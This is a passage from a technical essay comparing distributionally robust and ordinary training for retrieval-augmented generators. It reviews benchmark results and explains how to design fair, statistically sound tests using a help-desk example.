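Ding, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Robust RAG*, compare ways of training a generator to see whether elaborate robust training is still worthwhile as language models improve. In their main experiments, they fine-tuned four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on four question-answering datasets: Natural Questions, WebQuestions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA. At test time, a standard retriever supplied five Wikipedia passages per question.

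Six of the training strategies differ only in which passages the generator sees:

- RALM uses passages that contain the answer and drops questions for which the retriever found none.
- "Golden" also uses passages that contain the answer, but falls back on the top-ranked passage.
- "Top-1" always uses the top-ranked passage.
- "Random" picks any of the retrieved passages.
- "Irrelevant" takes a passage retrieved for a different question.
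- RetRobust mixes top-ranked, low-ranked and random passages.

The other two strategies change the loss. RAAT trains on several versions of each question's passages and minimises

L_max + w (L_max − L_min)²

where L_max and L_min are the largest and smallest losses among the versions, and w sets the size of the penalty. The strategy labelled IRM groups the training data by retrieval condition and minimises

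Σ_e R_e + β Var(R_1, …, R_m)

where R_e is the average loss under condition e. The variance term penalises differences between conditions.

RAAT comes closest to DRO. Its first term trains for the worst case over a short list of passage sets, with no limit on how far the adversary can move the weight. As λ_z approaches zero, V(x) in the joint objective approaches the same maximum. IRM's penalty resembles the variance approximation for a small KL ball, but it can also penalise a condition whose loss is unusually low. Ding and colleagues did not test a KL ball or Group DRO. They describe *ATM*'s adversarial training but give no results for it.

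The average exact-match scores over the four datasets were:

| Training strategy | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen1.5 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 2.2 | 34.8 | 30.0 | 33.0 |
| RALM | 35.6 | 41.4 | 36.2 | 38.4 |
| Golden | 39.3 | 46.0 | 38.7 | 40.8 |
| Top-1 | 41.7 | 49.2 | 39.3 | 41.2 |
| Random | 41.1 | 48.3 | 39.4 | 40.7 |
| Irrelevant | 39.8 | 45.9 | 38.3 | 39.7 |
| RetRobust | 40.7 | 47.8 | 40.0 | 41.3 |
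| RAAT | 40.6 | 44.3 | not reported | not reported |
| IRM | 46.7 | 46.9 | 37.7 | 40.6 |

On Llama 2, IRM beat the best simple strategy, top-1, by 5.1 points, but on Llama 3 it trailed top-1 by 2.3 points. The gap reversed because top-1's average rose by 7.5 points while IRM's hardly changed. About 60% of IRM's lead on Llama 2 comes from WebQuestions, which has only 278 test questions. RAAT did worse on Llama 3 than every other strategy except RALM, so training for the worst case over passages did not help the stronger model here.

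In the headline result, the relative gap between the best and worst of four strategies on TriviaQA shrank from 14.65% with Llama 2 to 4.36% with Llama 3. In exact-match points, it fell from 7.4 to 2.5.

How much the gap between the best and worst strategies shrinks depends on which strategies are compared. On Natural Questions, Ding and colleagues report a drop from 21.87% to 7.90%, but the second figure leaves out RALM, the weakest strategy. With RALM included, their scores give a drop from 33% to 26%. For Llama, the gap in the averages above fell from 11.1 to 7.8 points with RALM and from 7.4 to 4.8 without it. Both Qwen gaps were smaller and also narrowed. The gap therefore shrank in all of these comparisons, but it can shrink much less than the reported drop suggests.

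The results by model size don't fully match the researchers' finding that golden passages worked better for small models and random passages for larger ones. On Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, golden passages still had the higher exact-match score on both datasets tested (40.7 against 39.9 on HotpotQA, and 44.8 against 43.7 on Natural Questions).

They give less attention to their most relevant experiment for distribution shift, in which they trained the generators on HotpotQA and tested them on the other three datasets. With Llama 3, all the reported strategies other than RALM scored between 33.8 and 34.3 on Natural Questions. The best strategy trained on Natural Questions scored 44.4. So training on a different dataset lowered the score by about 10 points, while the choice among those strategies changed it by at most half a point.

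The differences between simple and elaborate training were already small for Llama 2, the weaker model, at 0.7 points on Natural Questions and 1.8 on TriviaQA. This supports using simple training, but not the idea that elaborate training stopped mattering under this shift because the models improved.

Training on a different dataset didn't always lower scores. Llama 3 scored up to 62.2 on TriviaQA after training on HotpotQA, compared with 60.8 after training on TriviaQA. A test set from a different source may therefore be a poor test of robustness, so it is worth checking that ERM gets worse on it.

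These experiments give a developer good reason to try plain fine-tuning on retrieved passages before anything more complicated. They can't show whether worst-case training within a KL ball would help. The newest generators tested date from 2024, and the retriever and document collection were the same in every experiment.

### When DRO ends up close to ordinary training

Outside retrieval, DRO has had mixed results against ERM. CVaR helped the worst-off group on face photographs, but it did not help on online comments without trimming. Robust satisficing helped most when some image classes were very rare in training. For retrievers, iDRO and tDRO gave mostly small average gains on English benchmarks. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (2025), a commentary on the field, notes that a DRO model's quality depends on how the developer specifies the uncertainty set,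 and designing useful sets is still an open problem.

DRO can also choose the same model as ERM. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) gives an example with a Wasserstein ball in which this happens for every radius below one. The risk after any shift is then the same, but the guarantees differ. The DRO bound includes only the part of the shift beyond the radius, plus a penalty for the radius. In the visa example with models A and B, DRO and ERM also choose the same model for any KL radius below 0.07. If a developer reports only that the bound improved, the system may be unchanged.

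The scoring of answers as right or wrong creates a further problem. Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and the adversary can reweight individual questions. The worst-case error rate is then the largest q for which

q log(q/e) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − e)) ≤ ρ

where e is the ordinary error rate. At ρ = 0.1, a system with 40% errors has a worst-case error rate of 62%, and one with 50% errors has a rate of 72%. Since q rises with e until it reaches 100%, the system with fewer ordinary errors never has the higher worst-case error rate. Reporting "worst-case accuracy" over a KL ball of test questions therefore adds nothing to a comparison that ordinary accuracy doesn't already provide.

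Training normally minimises −log p(y|x) instead of the error rate, so DRO can still select a different model. The ranking of models can also change if the adversary reweights categories of queries, as it does for models A and B when the visa share rises. A useful test therefore has to specify the categories or use real target data.

Reweighting can also become ineffective when a large model fits its training data almost perfectly. For example, a generator might have a training loss of 0.01 on both account and visa tickets, but a loss of 0.2 on new account tickets and 2.0 on new visa tickets. The adversary computes its weights from the training losses alone, so it doesn't give visa tickets more weight, even though the generator does much worse on new ones.

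Even a visa weight that the developer sets by hand may have little effect. A model that brings every training loss to zero minimises every weighted average of those losses. The weights can still influence which of many such models training reaches, but the objective has the same value for all of them.

Early stopping or stronger regularisation can keep the model from fitting every example, so that its training losses are still higher on hard queries. Alternatively, the developer can set the category weights from losses on held-out tickets, but then needs a third set of tickets to measure the result, because the held-out ones have influenced training. Overfitting may be less severe for a large generator fine-tuned for only one or two passes over its data. The developer can check this by comparing training and held-out losses for each category.

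### A fair test for the help desk

A convincing experiment would fix the test data before training starts. For example, the developer could train on tickets up to June and choose settings using July and August. The test sets could be tickets from the month after a product launch, tickets from a surge in visa queries, and questions about a rewritten manual. The developer would not use these sets to choose the radius, learning rate or stopping point.

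This takes some discipline, but others have done it. Anand, Santra and colleagues (*One Size Does Not Fit All!*, 2026) developed a method that chooses a retriever and generator for each query, then applied it to the FRAMES dataset without tuning on it. Ning preregistered the main test and its success criteria, and finalized all the answers before comparing them with the reference answers.

ERM should get as many tuning runs as DRO. If the developer tries five radii with four learning rates for DRO, ERM should also get 20 runs. Suppose 20 equally good models have test scores that vary independently by chance, with a standard deviation of one point. The best will score about 1.9 points above the average. If the developer picked the best of 20 DRO runs on the target set and compared it with a single ERM run, this chance advantage would look like a benefit of robust training.

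The experiment also needs baselines that address the same problems more simply:

| Baseline, trained with ERM | What a comparison with DRO would reveal |
|---|---|
| Plain data mixing, with more tickets from rare categories | Whether DRO finds better weights than a person would |
| A stronger generator | Whether the effort would be better spent on upgrading the model |
| A stronger retriever | Whether the main problem is finding the right page |
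| A refreshed document index | Whether the failures come from outdated pages |

The plain-mixing baseline (ERM) should use the same tickets as DRO, so if DRO trains on 500 extra visa tickets, ERM should too. The stronger retriever matters because Anand and colleagues found that better retrieval generally improved answers more than extra generator effort did, although both had diminishing returns. A further round of tests should give every system the refreshed index, since otherwise DRO could look useful only because the manual was out of date.

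To see which part of the system benefits from robust training, the developer can test all four combinations of an ordinary or robust retriever with an ordinary or robust generator. If the robust retriever does as well with the ordinary generator as with the robust one, the extra generator training isn't worth doing. A fifth system, trained jointly with the derived training loop, would have to beat the pair of separately trained robust parts to justify joint training.

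The developer should also calculate the KL divergence of each target mix from the training mix. If the visa surge has a divergence of 0.30 and the training radius was 0.07, the shift is outside the ball. A poor result would then be consistent with the guarantee, but it would suggest that the radius was too small for this help desk. If the training data contain only the old manual, the guarantee doesn't cover the rewritten one at any radius, so any gain there would be useful but unexpected.

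### Scoring retrieval and answers separately

Final accuracy alone can hide a change in one component, because retrieval can improve while answers get worse. In *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Muthyam (2026) varied the number of text chunks a system retrieved for each of 500 questions. When the number rose from two to five, the system found a chunk from the right source for 83.4% of questions instead of 72.6%, but exact-match accuracy fell from 45.5% to 36.7%. However, the generator was small and old, with a limit of 512 tokens, and the 11-model study found that more passages usually helped.

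Some failures happen before retrieval. When Muthyam split the documents into chunks of 80 tokens and discarded very short ones, 23 of the 500 answers disappeared from the collection, compared with three for chunks of 140 tokens. Training the retriever or generator cannot recover those answers, so the developer should count them separately.

For each category of query, a useful report would give the share of queries for which the right page reached the prompt, and the accuracy with and without it. Suppose the two systems have these results:

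| | Right page in prompt | Accuracy with the page | Accuracy without it | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 80% | 70% | 20% | 60% |
| DRO | 72% | 74% | 24% | 60% |

The two systems have the same totals, but the DRO system has a worse retriever. Its generator appears to be better, although the two generators received the right page for different sets of questions. Giving both generators the same passage lists would make the comparison fairer.

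The answer format can also affect the outcome. *Which Reranking Conclusions Survive the Answer Interface?* (2026) tests whether a difference between two retrieval methods persists when only the way the generator must answer changes. Earlier work had reported accuracy gains of up to about 35% from adding random documents to the prompt. *The Powerless Noise* (2026) reproduced this effect under the original settings, but with looser limits on the prompt and the output, the baseline improved and the apparent benefit was not robust. A DRO experiment should therefore use at least two reasonable answer formats and check that the ERM system isn't failing merely because its answers are too long.

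### How many questions the test needs

With 400 questions and 50% accuracy, the standard error is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 400) = 0.025

or 2.5 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from about 45% to 55%. If two systems answered separate sets of 400 questions, the standard error of the difference between them would be about 3.5 points. Many of the gains reported for robust training are smaller than that.

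Giving both systems the same questions makes the comparison more precise. Let d be the share of questions that exactly one system answers correctly, and Δ the difference in accuracy. For n questions, the standard error of the difference is

√((d − Δ²) / n)

Suppose only the DRO model is right on 24 of the 400 questions and only the ERM model is right on 16. Then the disagreement rate d is 10%, the accuracy difference Δ is 2 points and the standard error is 1.6 points. The 95% interval runs from −1.1 to 5.1 points. Because it includes zero, we can't tell whether DRO helped. At the same disagreement rate, narrowing the interval to plus or minus one point would take about 3,800 questions.

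Rare kinds of query need to be sampled separately. If 2% of the 400 questions concern visas, only eight questions measure accuracy on that category, and the standard error is about 18 points if accuracy is 50%. The developer could instead collect 400 visa questions, then weight each category's accuracy by its share of real queries to estimate overall accuracy.

The lowest score among many categories tends to understate that category's true accuracy. With ten categories of 40 questions each, all with a true accuracy of 50%, the lowest observed score would average about 38%. The category with that score would tend to improve in a second test even if the system didn't change. It is better to name the categories of interest in advance, or to find the weakest one on validation data and measure it on fresh questions.

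A generator can give different answers to the same question, so each system should answer each question at least twice. Repeated answers to a question aren't independent, so Ning resampled whole questions, keeping all the answers to each one together. The same method works for paired comparisons of ERM and DRO. The resulting confidence intervals reflect only variation from the choice of questions. Training each system several times with different random seeds would show how much the results vary between training runs.

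### Results that can look like robustness

Robust training can make a system much better at handling the kind of change it was trained for without helping it handle any other. For instance, a generator trained on prompts with Wi-Fi pages may learn to ignore them, then fail when a plausible but outdated VPN page appears. *ATM*'s gains were smaller when a different language model wrote the false passages. At least one target set should therefore contain a type of change absent from training.

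Extra data can improve results even without worst-case training. In the electricity-forecasting experiment, adding generated data to ordinary training did slightly better than KL-DRO. tDRO's gain on the MIRACL benchmark may similarly come partly from the larger share of MIRACL data in training. The plain-mixing baseline helps separate these effects, especially if one version uses DRO's final weights as fixed sampling proportions. If that version does as well as DRO, changing the weights during training added no benefit beyond finding useful proportions.

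A smaller drop in accuracy can also be misleading. If a shift lowers ERM's accuracy from 80% to 70% and DRO's from 68% to 66%, DRO loses only two points instead of ten, but ERM is still more accurate both before and after the shift.

Worst-group accuracy has a similar problem. Suppose ERM answers 80% of account queries and 50% of visa queries correctly, while DRO answers 74% and 55%. DRO has higher worst-group accuracy, but its overall accuracy is higher only if visa queries make up more than about 55% of the total. If their share never exceeds 20% in the target sets, ERM has higher overall accuracy on all of them. A company that chooses DRO because visa mistakes are especially costly should compare the systems on total cost instead.
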